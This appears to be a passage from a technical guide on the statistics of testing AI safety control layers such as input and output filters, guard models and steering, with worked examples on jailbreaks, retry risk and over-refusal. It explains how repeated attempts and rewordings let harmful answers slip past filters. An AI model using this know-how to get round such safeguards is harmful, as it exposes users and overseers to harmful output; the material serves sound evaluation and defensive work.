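SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. σ²_between measures how much prompts differ in their chance of a harmful answer, and σ²_within measures how much the answers to a single prompt vary. Suppose σ²_between is 0.0625 and σ²_within is 0.05, which would fit a harmful-answer rate of about 13%.

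| Prompts | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.50 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.20 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.06 points |

Doubling the number of prompts reduces the error more than having the model answer each prompt five times, and it requires fewer than half as many answers. With 500 prompts, the error would still be 1.12 points even with unlimited repeats, because repeating the same prompts doesn't measure how the model would respond to others.

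Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about the overall rate. If a model always refuses a certain request, a second refusal adds no information. The 2,500 answers in the example provide about as much information as single answers to 776 different prompts. An evaluator who treated them as independent would calculate an error of 0.67 points instead of 1.20. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator can average the answers to each prompt and calculate the error from those averages.

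Rewordings and translations of one request cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses it by randomly sampling whole questions, keeping all the rewordings of each question together. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored this grouping.

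Some evaluators run the whole test several times and report how much the score varies. In the example, single runs on the same 500 prompts would typically differ from their average by 1.00 point. This figure leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so it is the right one only if those 500 prompts are all that matters. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about a control layer usually concern the wider population.

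Repeats are more valuable when the evaluator compares the same prompts with and without the layer. Much of the difference in difficulty between prompts cancels out in this comparison, but the random variation in both runs remains. Suppose the layer's effect has a variance of 0.01 across prompts, and random variation in the two runs adds a combined variance of 0.10 for each prompt. With 500 prompts, collecting five answers per prompt in each condition instead of one would reduce the standard error from 1.48 points to 0.77. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that random variation in answers was usually the larger source of error in paired comparisons of models, and expects repeats to help even more when the two models are similar.

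New prompts still give more information per answer than repeats. In the same example, 2,500 prompts with one answer in each condition would reduce the error to 0.66 points. Repeats make sense when good prompts are scarce, perhaps because experts have to write them, or when the evaluator needs to know how often the model fails on a particular prompt.

### Average risk and risk under retrying

Repetition matters most when a user can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

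Two models with the same average rate of harmful answers can differ greatly in how many harmful requests they eventually answer when a user retries. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of answering each of 100 harmful requests, while another always answers two of them and always refuses the other 98. Both give an average of two harmful answers when the evaluator sends each request once. After 50 attempts at each request, the first model will have answered about 64 of them at least once, while the second will still have answered only two. The evaluator should therefore report the average risk and the risk under retrying separately.

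Broadwater argues that testing each prompt only a few times underestimates risk. This is true of the risk from users who retry a prompt, but testing each prompt once does not systematically underestimate the average rate of unsafe answers.

Repeating a harmful request can get a harmful answer even without a jailbreak. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests. Matching refusal phrases put the figure at 100%, because one mislabelled answer among the 100 is enough for a request to count as a success.

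Larsen estimated how many attempts a user would need to get a full answer, based on the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one in 20 runs. The median was two attempts. However, these combinations were only 13% of the total, and 20 runs will miss many prompts with a low chance of failure.

An evaluator with a few runs per prompt can estimate the risk for any smaller number of attempts. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, does this with four runs. If f of the four fail, the chance that a random choice of n runs includes at least one failure is:

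1 − C(4 − f, n)/C(4, n)

C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from a. With one failure in four runs, the estimated chance of at least one failure is 25% for one attempt and 50% for two. With only four runs, the formula can't be used for more than four attempts. Four safe runs also don't prove that a prompt is safe, because a prompt with a 2% failure rate would pass all four about 92% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 2% or more on one prompt with 95% confidence takes 149 runs without a failure.

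Widely used products receive far more requests than any test can include. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, then projects the highest probability expected in a larger set of prompts. When it used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this imprecise can help identify a problem, but they can't show a small improvement from a control layer.

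Evaluators should fix the number of attempts before the test, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends, because choosing it afterwards lets them pick the most favourable result. They must also use the same kind of attempt in both conditions, since sending identical text 50 times is a different test from sending 50 rewordings.

### How filters respond to retrying

When a user repeats a prompt, an input filter normally makes the same decision because it receives the same text, but an output filter checks a new answer each time and may catch one but miss the next.

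Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each harmful request 10% of the time. An input filter blocks the same 80% of requests every time, and an output filter catches 80% of the harmful answers. Either filter alone reduces the average rate to 2%, but the risks differ if a user tries each request 50 times. With the input filter, the 20% of requests that it allows almost always produce a harmful answer at least once, so the overall risk is about 20%. With the output filter, every request has a 2% chance per attempt of a harmful answer getting through, so the risk rises to 64%. That risk would be lower if the output filter consistently caught the harmful answers to some requests and missed those to others.

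Because the input filter is consistent, a legitimate user whose question it wrongly blocks won't get an answer by resending it. Resending may work with an output filter, since the model may write a different answer that the filter allows.

Filters that use a language model could change their decisions when rerun on the same input, but *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that this rarely happened with a guard model that writes out new reasoning before each decision. Probes that read a model's internal state are also fairly consistent on prompts. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that batch size had little effect on that state while the model read a prompt.

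Changing the text of a request is more likely to change an input filter's decision than repeating the request exactly. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to users' queries, as many search-based assistants do, and found that input filters changed their decisions in about 14% of cases. A test of retrying should therefore include rewordings as well as exact repeats, or it will make input filters look too strong.

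### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the evaluator runs every prompt with every combination of system prompt, temperature and model, both with and without the layer, and repeats each run with several seeds. With 200 prompts, three system prompts, two temperatures, four models and five seeds, this requires 24,000 answers with the layer and 24,000 without it.

A crossed design can reveal interactions that changing one setting at a time can miss, meaning cases in which the layer's effect depends on another setting. A layer might cut the harmful-answer rate from 20% to 5% under one system prompt but only to 18% under another. An evaluator who tested the layer with only the first system prompt would miss the difference.

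Seeds need different treatment from the other factors because seed 42 on one model has no relation to seed 42 on another. Even on the same model, using the same seed doesn't keep the answers alike once the layer changes the text. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, therefore treats runs as repeats within each combination of the other factors. The evaluator needs at least two runs per combination because a design with only one can't separate random noise from interactions, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out.

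Testing every combination of factors soon becomes expensive. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small pilot to find which factors matter, followed by a larger test that concentrates on those. On 141 answers from a safety benchmark, differences between judges were the largest source of uncertainty in the average score. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%. The repeats were new labels for the same answers, so this result does not show that collecting repeated answers from the tested model is wasteful.

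Varying the system prompt in the pilot is often worthwhile. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tried alternative system prompts on 36 biology research requests and five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points on the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points on the other three. The researchers suggest that Anthropic's service as a whole, rather than the model alone, determines refusals, which would explain why the system prompt made little difference on its models.

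### Why results may not carry over to other models

Models vary widely in how often they refuse requests before a control layer is added. On the full set of 141 requests in *RefusalBench*, refusal rates ranged from below 1% to about 95% across 19 models. A layer therefore has much more room to increase refusals on some models than on others.

The same layer can also work better on one model than on another. *AEGIS* (2025) automatically tuned a prompt on GPT-4.1-mini to detect attempts to hijack a model's instructions, then tested it unchanged on three other models.

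| Model | Attacks detected before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4% | 39% |

The detection rate improved on all four models, but the result on GPT-4.1-mini was a very poor predictor of performance on GPT-4.1-nano. *SafeRedirect* (2026) reports a similar spread among models given a safety system prompt, with unsafe answer rates of 0% on GPT-5.2, 17.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.7% on a MiniMax model.

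The same technical change can weaken refusals in one model and strengthen them in another. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied a method that makes some models faster by using fewer of their internal components. It isn't a control layer, but under a jailbreak that forbids refusals, it raised the harmful-answer rate by 18.4 points on Qwen1.5-MoE and made two other models safer. Reruns of the unmodified models never changed the rate by more than 2.75 points, so chance can't explain the large increase.

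Some control layers work on several models. The main tests in *ReasoningGuard* (2025) used models based on Llama and Qwen, and the paper reports strong protection on three other models. Two of those three also came from the Qwen team, so the results are weaker evidence that the layer works generally than results from three unrelated models would be.

Testing more prompts doesn't make up for testing only a few models. In the AEGIS results, detection rose by 14, 36 and 35 points on the three models not used for tuning, an average of 28. If these were a random sample of models, a 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from about −3 to 59 points. Testing thousands more prompts on the same three models would barely narrow that interval. When a developer replaces the model behind a layer, even with a newer version from the same company, the evaluator needs to test with and without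 the layer again.

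## How to test for less harm and no loss of helpfulness

In a paired comparison, the evaluator runs every prompt with and without the control layer. Most prompts get the same result in both runs. Only the prompts whose result changes show whether the layer made things better or worse.

### Counting the prompts that change

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 benign prompts to a model with and without a layer:

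| | Answered with the layer | Refused with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered without the layer** | 936 | 14 |
| **Refused without the layer** | 8 | 42 |

The model answered 950 of 1,000 prompts without the layer and 944 with it, a loss of 0.6 percentage points. With the layer, it refused 14 prompts it had otherwise answered and answered 8 it had otherwise refused. The other 978 prompts had the same outcome both ways, so they don't affect the difference.

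McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose results changed when the layer was added. If the layer makes no difference overall, each of the 22 changes is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time, so the p-value is 0.29. This is no real evidence that the layer reduces helpfulness, but it isn't evidence that helpfulness is intact either. To show that helpfulness is intact, the evaluator needs to know how large the loss could plausibly be.

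Let b be the number of prompts that got worse, c the number that got better and n the total. Scoring each prompt as 1 if it got worse, −1 if it got better and 0 if it stayed the same gives an average loss of (b − c)/n. The standard error of that average is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

In the example, the standard error is √(22 − 36/1,000)/1,000, or 0.47 points. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about −0.2 to 1.4 points.

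Comparing only the two totals, as if they came from different prompts, would give a standard error of 1.00 points and an interval from −1.0 to 2.2. Miller recommended paired analysis for language models in 2024 because it gives this extra precision without requiring more answers. Pairing helps more when the same prompts are hard in both runs. If the scores vary equally in both runs, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the estimated loss. In the table above, the correlation is 0.78 and the variance falls by 78%.

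The same method can test whether the layer makes the model safer. Suppose a layer stops harmful answers to 30 of 500 harmful requests but causes harmful answers to 5 others. The harmful-answer rate falls by 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 7.3, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.00002. The corrections for judge errors described earlier are needed here too.

The formula for the standard error fails when very few prompts change. If none of 1,000 prompts changed, it would give a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the layer has no effect. Toshiro Tango's 1998 method gives a more sensible 90% interval, from −0.27 to 0.27 points.

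The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, so rewordings of one request have to stay in one group. Ignoring such problems can change the conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error in the example were 50% too small, the correct interval would reach 2.1 points instead of 1.4. None of the remedies is new, and every method in *evalci* (2026), a software library for paired and grouped comparisons of language models, is decades old.

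### Testing whether the loss is small enough

McNemar's test assumes that the layer makes no difference and looks for evidence against this. In a non-inferiority test, the starting assumption is that the loss of helpfulness is at least as large as the margin δ, and the layer passes only if the data contradict this. The evaluator checks whether the upper end of the 90% interval for the loss is below δ. A layer whose true loss equals δ then has about a 5% chance of passing by luck.

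In the example, the upper end is about 1.4 points, so the layer passes with a 2-point margin but not with a 1-point margin. It fails the 1-point margin because 1,000 prompts are too few to rule out a loss slightly above one point. This does not show that the layer loses more than one point, and the best estimate of the loss is still 0.6 points.

An equivalence test is stricter than a non-inferiority test because both ends of the interval have to lie within the margin. It suits a claim that a change has no effect in either direction. NIST (2020) demonstrated equivalence tests for comparing measuring instruments, including those that give yes/no results. For helpfulness, a non-inferiority test is usually enough, because it isn't a problem if a control layer makes a model more helpful.

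### Choosing the margin

The margin for lost helpfulness should depend on how much the loss would harm users. If a service receives a million benign requests a day, a rise of two percentage points in the refusal rate means 20,000 more refusals daily. This may be tolerable if users can rephrase their questions, but not if many of them are asking about an overdose.

Each set of prompts needs its own margin. Over-refusal tests overstate the loss of helpfulness in ordinary use, so a two-point loss may be acceptable on such a test but serious on a sample of ordinary requests.

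The margin also has to be smaller than the benefit that could be lost. Suppose a developer replaces a filter with a cheaper one and claims that the new one is no less safe. If the original filter lowered the harmful-answer rate by five percentage points, a replacement that does nothing could pass a test with a five-point margin.

Small losses can build up over successive versions. If a developer compares each version of a layer with the previous one and allows a loss of two points each time, five updates could reduce helpfulness by almost ten points without failing a test. The developer can prevent this by comparing every version with the model with no layer added.

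The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who knew the interval ended at 1.4 could choose a margin of 1.5, find a plausible reason for it and report that the layer had passed. Publishing the margin in advance, together with the prompts and planned analysis, prevents this.

Official guidance gives limited help with the choice. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance on selecting benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). The guide recommends calculating whether a test has enough questions, but it does not cover refusal tests, red-teaming or how to interpret results. According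 to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST published another draft in August to help organisations design their own evaluations.

### How many prompts the test needs

A layer with no net loss can still fail if the test is too small. The approximate number of prompts needed is:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)²·ψ/δ²

Here ψ is the share of prompts whose result changes in either direction. Setting z_α to 1.645 gives a 5% chance of wrongly passing a layer whose loss equals the margin. Setting z_β to 0.84 gives an 80% chance (80% power) of passing a layer with no net loss. The standard error is about √(ψ/n) when b and c are similar, so the formula makes the margin equal to z_α + z_β standard errors.

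| Share of prompts that change | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2%, as in the example | 340 prompts | 1,360 prompts |
| 10% | 1,550 prompts | 6,180 prompts |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The evaluator can estimate ψ from a pilot on the tuning prompts. Random variation in the answers raises ψ, but the evaluator can partly offset this by collecting several answers to each prompt.

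These numbers assume that the layer causes no net loss. If it does cause one, the developer has to subtract the true loss from δ in the formula. With a true loss of 0.6 points and a margin of one point, only 0.4 points remain, and the test needs about 8,500 prompts. A developer who expects a small loss should choose the number of prompts accordingly.

The safety test often needs fewer prompts because the expected effect is larger. In the earlier example, the layer changed the result for 7% of the harmful requests and lowered the harmful-answer rate by five points. With five points in place of the margin, about 170 requests give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

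### When harmful answers are rare

If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 independent trials, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1%. At a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The upper limit after n trials without a harmful answer is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. Ten rewordings each of 30 requests do not count as 300 independent trials, and if the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles.

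Showing that a layer reduces a rare harm is harder still. Suppose the baseline gives three harmful answers to 300 requests, and the layer prevents all three and causes no new ones. If the layer had no real effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would be improvements 12.5% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Getting that probability below 5% takes at least five prevented harmful answers and no new ones. If the baseline's harmful-answer rate is 1%, a test of even a perfect layer needs about 670 requests for an 80% chance of reaching five.

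An evaluator can save effort by testing the layer only on requests that the baseline answered harmfully in an earlier run, but has to run the baseline on them again. Otherwise, even a layer that does nothing will appear to reduce harm. If the model answers each of these requests harmfully half the time, about half of them will get a safe answer on the next run with or without the layer.

### Why both parts have to pass

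A change can improve a model's helpfulness or its safety while worsening the other. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE with fewer of its internal components, it refused 18.8% of the safe XSTest prompts instead of 24.0%, and its MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points. But the change also made harmful answers much more common under a jailbreak, which tests of helpfulness alone would not have shown.

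Averaging the results on harmful and benign requests into a single score can hide an unacceptable loss of helpfulness. A layer that prevents harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests but wrongly refuses an additional 6% of benign ones would raise the average by two points, even if the agreed margin for lost helpfulness was one point.

Because the layer has to pass both tests, the evaluator can use the ordinary 5% level for each. A layer that doesn't improve safety has at most about a 5% chance of passing the safety test, so its chance of passing both is no higher. The same limit applies to a layer that loses too much helpfulness.

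Requiring a layer to pass both tests makes good layers fail more often. If a good layer has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing both. Raising the chance for each test to 90% raises the chance of passing both to 81%. In the helpfulness example with a 2-point margin, this takes about 470 prompts instead of 340.

### How testing many categories produces false findings

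Evaluators often break results down by topic, language or type of attack. If a layer has no effect and the evaluator tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer could then report that the layer reduces harmful answers about weapons, or a critic could report that it increases them, when the difference arose by chance.

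The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Sture Holm's method from 1979 is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. In Holm's method, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first one that fails.

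Corrections of this kind protect against false alarms, but they don't show that each category is free of losses. With 1,000 benign prompts spread over 20 categories, each category has only 50. Testing a 2-point margin separately in each would take 340 prompts per category, or 6,800 in total. Even then, a layer with no net loss would have an 80% chance of passing each test, and so about a 1% chance of passing all 20 (0.8²⁰). Raising the chance of passing all 20 to 80% would take about 17,000 prompts in total.

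A more practical plan is to specify a few main tests in advance, including one for each group the layer is likely to affect. The evaluator can still look through the other categories, but needs to confirm any surprising result there on new prompts.

### A framework for detecting degraded models

Engineers have a similar problem when they make a model more efficient, for example by storing its numbers with fewer digits, and want to know whether its answers got worse. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework based on McNemar's test. Because the framework tests only for losses, it uses a one-sided version, which calculates how likely coin tosses are to produce at least b losses among b + c changes.

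The framework combines results from several benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up b and c over all the benchmarks. It works best when the damage is spread widely.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to check how often chance alone would produce evidence as strong on any of them. It works best when only one benchmark suffers.
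- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values, so several weak signs can add up. Two benchmarks with p-values of 0.08 give a combined p-value of 0.04.

The max-drop test could reveal that a control layer makes performance collapse only in mathematics, a drop that a large pool of other questions might dilute. The framework flags a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%, so its false alarm rate could be as high as 15%, although it was lower in simulations.

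Kübler and colleagues tried the framework on several models, with 25,282 questions for the smallest. Four changes that should make no difference, such as using other hardware, altered the scores of 1.3% to 2.8% of answers through rounding alone, and the framework flagged none of the four. On Llama-3.1-8B, two forms of compression changed similar shares of the answers, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first left accuracy almost unchanged, while the second lowered it by 0.79 points, with a pooled p-value of 0.00002. The number of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of damage unless the evaluator also checks whether they got better or worse.

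A statistically significant loss can still be acceptable, as that second result shows. Its standard error was 0.19 points, so the upper end of the 90% interval for the loss is about 1.1 points. The loss is almost certainly real, but it is small enough that it would pass a test with a 2-point margin.

The paper reports that the tests can detect losses as small as 0.3 points, but the evidence for that figure is limited. It comes from one compressed model, with a pooled p-value of 0.025. That result would not remain significant after a Holm correction across the 17 altered models that the study compared with their originals.

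Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving money by removing questions whose scores rarely change. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions, and found 5,604 whose score never changed. The remaining questions contained 86% to 89% of the score changes caused by two forms of compression. This shortcut is riskier for control layers, because a filter that reacts to a keyword can block a question that the model had always answered, and the shortened test would miss it. Removing half of the questions also doubles the apparent loss if all the changes are in the half that remains, so the margin has to be adjusted.

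### A worked case: SafeStart

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used most of these methods in *SafeStart*, a study of mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Using about two thirds of the usual number of experts makes a model faster but can weaken its refusals. Their remedy, also called SafeStart, uses the usual number for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, where most of the damage arises, and the smaller number afterwards. They wanted to know whether a change made for speed leaves safety intact, much as someone evaluating a control layer wants to know whether it leaves helpfulness intact.

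#### The planned tests

The main analysis tested seven models on 472 harmful requests. Each request came in three forms: plain, with a jailbreak that forbids refusals, and with a jailbreak that dictates the opening words of the answer. This made 21 tests, one for each model and form. The researchers later added two models outside this planned set.

On Qwen1.5-MoE, with the jailbreak that forbids refusals, using fewer experts made 101 safe answers harmful and 14 harmful answers safe. The share of harmful answers therefore rose by (101 − 14)/472, or 18.4 percentage points. The simple formula gives a 95% interval from 14.3 to 22.6, almost the same as the 14.4 to 22.7 that the researchers got by repeatedly resampling the prompts.

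Eleven of the 21 tests had p-values below 0.05, and ten remained significant after Holm's correction. Six of those ten were increases in harmful answers and four were decreases. The eleventh, an increase of 5.3 points on the model OLMoE, had a p-value of 0.018, which was above the 0.0045 threshold for that step of Holm's method.

A net change of zero can hide real changes in behaviour. On plain requests, modifying Qwen1.5-MoE turned 14 safe answers harmful and 14 harmful answers safe, so McNemar's test showed no significant difference. But those 28 changes were far more than the nine between two runs of the unmodified model. If a control layer caused similar offsetting changes on benign requests, the overall refusal rate would stay the same, but some users would lose answers they used to get.

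#### Reruns of the unmodified model

To measure the noise, the researchers ran each unmodified model four more times with the requests in a different order. Four of the 84 comparisons with the first run had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about 4.2. An evaluator who saw only those four might have reported them as effects.

The results for DeepSeek-MoE-16B, one of the models added later, show the risk of relying on a single baseline run. With the jailbreak that forbids refusals, all four reruns had harmful-answer rates 1.5 to 3.6 points lower than the first run's, and the largest difference had a p-value of 0.0005. A useless control layer would probably have seemed to work if it had been compared with that first run.

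*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also compares a model with itself, and adds positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. For a control layer, a positive control could be a filter that blocks 5% of benign prompts at random. If that filter passes a test that allows helpfulness to drop by at most 2 points, something is wrong with the test.

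#### Judges and human labels

Two automatic judges labelled the answers. The large increase on Qwen1.5-MoE was 18.4 points by Llama Guard 3's labels and 16.5 by the HarmBench classifier's. Two people also labelled 587 answers without knowing which version of a model had written them, and they agreed on whether an answer was harmful 97.3% of the time.

The increase was only 13.6 points by the human labels. Llama Guard 3 counted most partial answers as harmful, and using fewer experts produced more partial answers. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Llama Guard 3 found a significant increase of 6.6 points, but the increase by the human labels was 2.5 points (p = 0.09). Counting partial answers as harmful raised the human-labeled increase to 4.7 points, which was significant, so the conclusion for that model depends on whether partial answers count as failures.

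#### The held-out test

The researchers chose a margin of three points, but they acknowledge that they set it and the list of 21 tests only after two models had run. For a stricter check, they collected 889 new harmful requests and wrote the analysis program on 28 October 2026, before generating any answers to those requests. They also published a digital fingerprint of the program so others can check that nobody changed it afterwards.

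The table shows the results for the three models whose refusals had weakened significantly under the jailbreak that forbids them.

| Model | Increase with fewer experts | Increase with SafeStart | Upper end of 90% interval with SafeStart | Passes the 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points | 1.8 points | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points | 2.1 points | Yes |
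| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | 4.4 points | No |

SafeStart was non-inferior to the original on two of the three models. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it removed a little over half of the increase, but the remaining increase could be larger than three points.

Two of the models had the opposite verdicts on the original 472 requests. DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed, with the upper end of its interval at 2.9 points, just inside the margin, and OLMoE failed, with an upper end of 3.2, just outside it. Results this close to a margin can easily reverse with new prompts, which is a reason to use larger samples. Pooling the three models on those 472 requests gave an upper end of 1.6 points, which is well inside the margin but would have hidden the uncertainty about each model.

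A margin of three points also allows a different relative increase on each model. On the held-out requests, the original Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful answers 43.6% of the time, so three more points would be an increase of about 7%. OLMoE's rate was 13.0%, so the same three points would be an increase of about 23%. For a model that rarely gives harmful answers, an evaluator may need a much smaller margin, and therefore many more prompts.

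## Choosing the threshold and comparing trade-offs

Many control layers have a setting that makes them stricter or more lenient. A filter scores how harmful each request looks and blocks those that score at or above a threshold, which is its setting. For activation steering, the setting is the strength α. Each value of the setting produces an operating point, which is the pair of rates of harmful answers and over-refusals at that value. Moving the setting through its whole range traces a curve.

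When an evaluator lowers a filter's threshold, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, and perhaps more, so the number of harmful answers can't rise and the number of over-refusals can't fall. With steering, either number could go up or down, because steering changes the answers themselves.

Testing a layer at one operating point cannot show whether the layer is poor or just badly set. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), which tests guards for models that read images, calls such a result "a dot on the plane". In its tests, reducing the permitted over-refusal rate from 40% to 35% raised attack success from 49% to 66%, but increasing it from 40% to 80% did not reduce attack success. An evaluator who tested only 40% and 80% would have concluded that the setting has little effect.

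### The Jev study

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, traced a curve for Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's question, such as whether a prompt is harmful. They placed it around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and used 970 public prompts. These were 520 openly harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench, plus 200 harmful and 250 safe prompts from XSTest. They compared three configurations:

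- The model alone.
- A single gate, which blocks a prompt if Jev's score is 0.5 or higher.
- A tiered gate, which blocks prompts scoring 0.9 or higher and passes those below 0.3. For scores in between, the model writes an answer and Jev decides whether that answer is harmful.

The researchers generated and stored one answer to each prompt, along with Jev's scores for every prompt and for all 774 answers that were not refusals. They then calculated what each configuration would have done. Because every configuration was tested on the same answers, any difference in results comes from the filter, not from random variation in the model. This method works for filters but not for system prompts or steering, because those change the answers.

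| Configuration | AdvBench answered | Harmful XSTest answered | All harmful answered | Safe XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 67.1% | 89.0% | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Single gate | 0.4% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered gate | 0.6% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The single gate greatly reduced answers to harmful prompts, but it also blocked 24 safe prompts that the model had answered or could have answered without it. That is a loss of 9.6 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 6.5 to 12.7. Because the interval extends above 10, the gate would fail even a ten-point margin on this set.

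The study's results at other thresholds show how the exchange between the two kinds of error changes:

| Threshold of the single gate | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Safe prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| 0.90 | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| 0.765 | 33 (4.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| 0.51 | 17 (2.4%) | 25 (10.0%) |
| 0.50 | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |

Adding the filter at a threshold of 0.90 prevented 480 answers to harmful prompts but added one refusal. Lowering the threshold to 0.765 prevented 14 more answers but added six refusals, and lowering it again to 0.51 prevented another 16 answers but added 15 refusals. The final reduction, to the study's main setting of 0.50, added two refusals and prevented no more answers.

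Nearly all of this change comes from XSTest. Jev's average score was 0.98 for AdvBench prompts, 0.87 for harmful XSTest prompts and 0.14 for safe ones. Even at a threshold of 0.90, only five AdvBench prompts got an answer, so testing on AdvBench alone would have made the threshold look unimportant.

### What random blocking would achieve

Random blocking, the placebo for a filter, also prevents some harmful answers. Suppose a program blocks a random share q of all requests. The model already refuses 1.2% of the safe prompts, so refusals reach 10.8% when:

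1.2% + 98.8% × q = 10.8%

This gives q ≈ 9.7%. The program blocks the same share of harmful prompts, which leaves 73.2% × (1 − 0.097), or about 66%, answered. Random blocking therefore accounts for about 7 points of the single gate's 71-point reduction. The other 64 points, from 66% down to 2.4%, come from the information in Jev's scores.

The more requests a layer refuses, the more unsafe ones it will block by chance. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences, each at one setting, on six models. Self-Defend, which has the system reflect on a request before answering, blocked the most on five of the six models. On Gemma-2-9B it cut the share of unsafe requests accepted from 11.1% to zero, but it also refused more than half of the safe XSTest prompts. Blocking half of all requests at random would have cut the share of unsafe requests accepted to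 about 5.5%.

A simple classifier is a harder baseline to beat than random blocking. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared monitors that read a model's activations with a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. One monitor, Latent Guard, read the activations at the end of the user's request. When trained on the same examples, Latent Guard and the word counter each caught about 24% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

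### Comparing layers at the same over-refusal rate

In the Jev study, the single gate let fewer harmful prompts through and the tiered gate refused fewer safe ones. These results don't show which design is better, because the tiered gate was also more lenient. To find out, the evaluator has to compare them at the same over-refusal rate.

With its threshold raised to 0.765, the single gate refused 4.0% of safe prompts, the same share as the tiered gate. It then answered fewer harmful prompts, 4.6% compared with the tiered gate's 5.6%. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also retuned all three of the tiered gate's thresholds, which reduced the share of harmful prompts it answered to 3.9%. That is five prompts out of 720 better than the single gate, and it requires a second check on 3.0% of requests. At a 10% refusal rate, the advantage shrinks to two prompts.

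The study counts every answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, even if the answer is harmless, so it penalizes the tiered gate for letting harmless answers through, which is the gate's purpose. Of the 40 harmful prompts it answered, 29 had passed the second check. One was a request for where to find people to shoot, and Jev gave the model's answer a harm score of only 0.01. If all 29 answers were harmless, the tiered gate's true harmful-answer rate would be at most 11 in 720, or 1.5%. But Jev scored the answers without seeing the prompts, so it may have missed some harm. To settle which design is better, someone would have to read those 29 answers and the ones the single gate let through.

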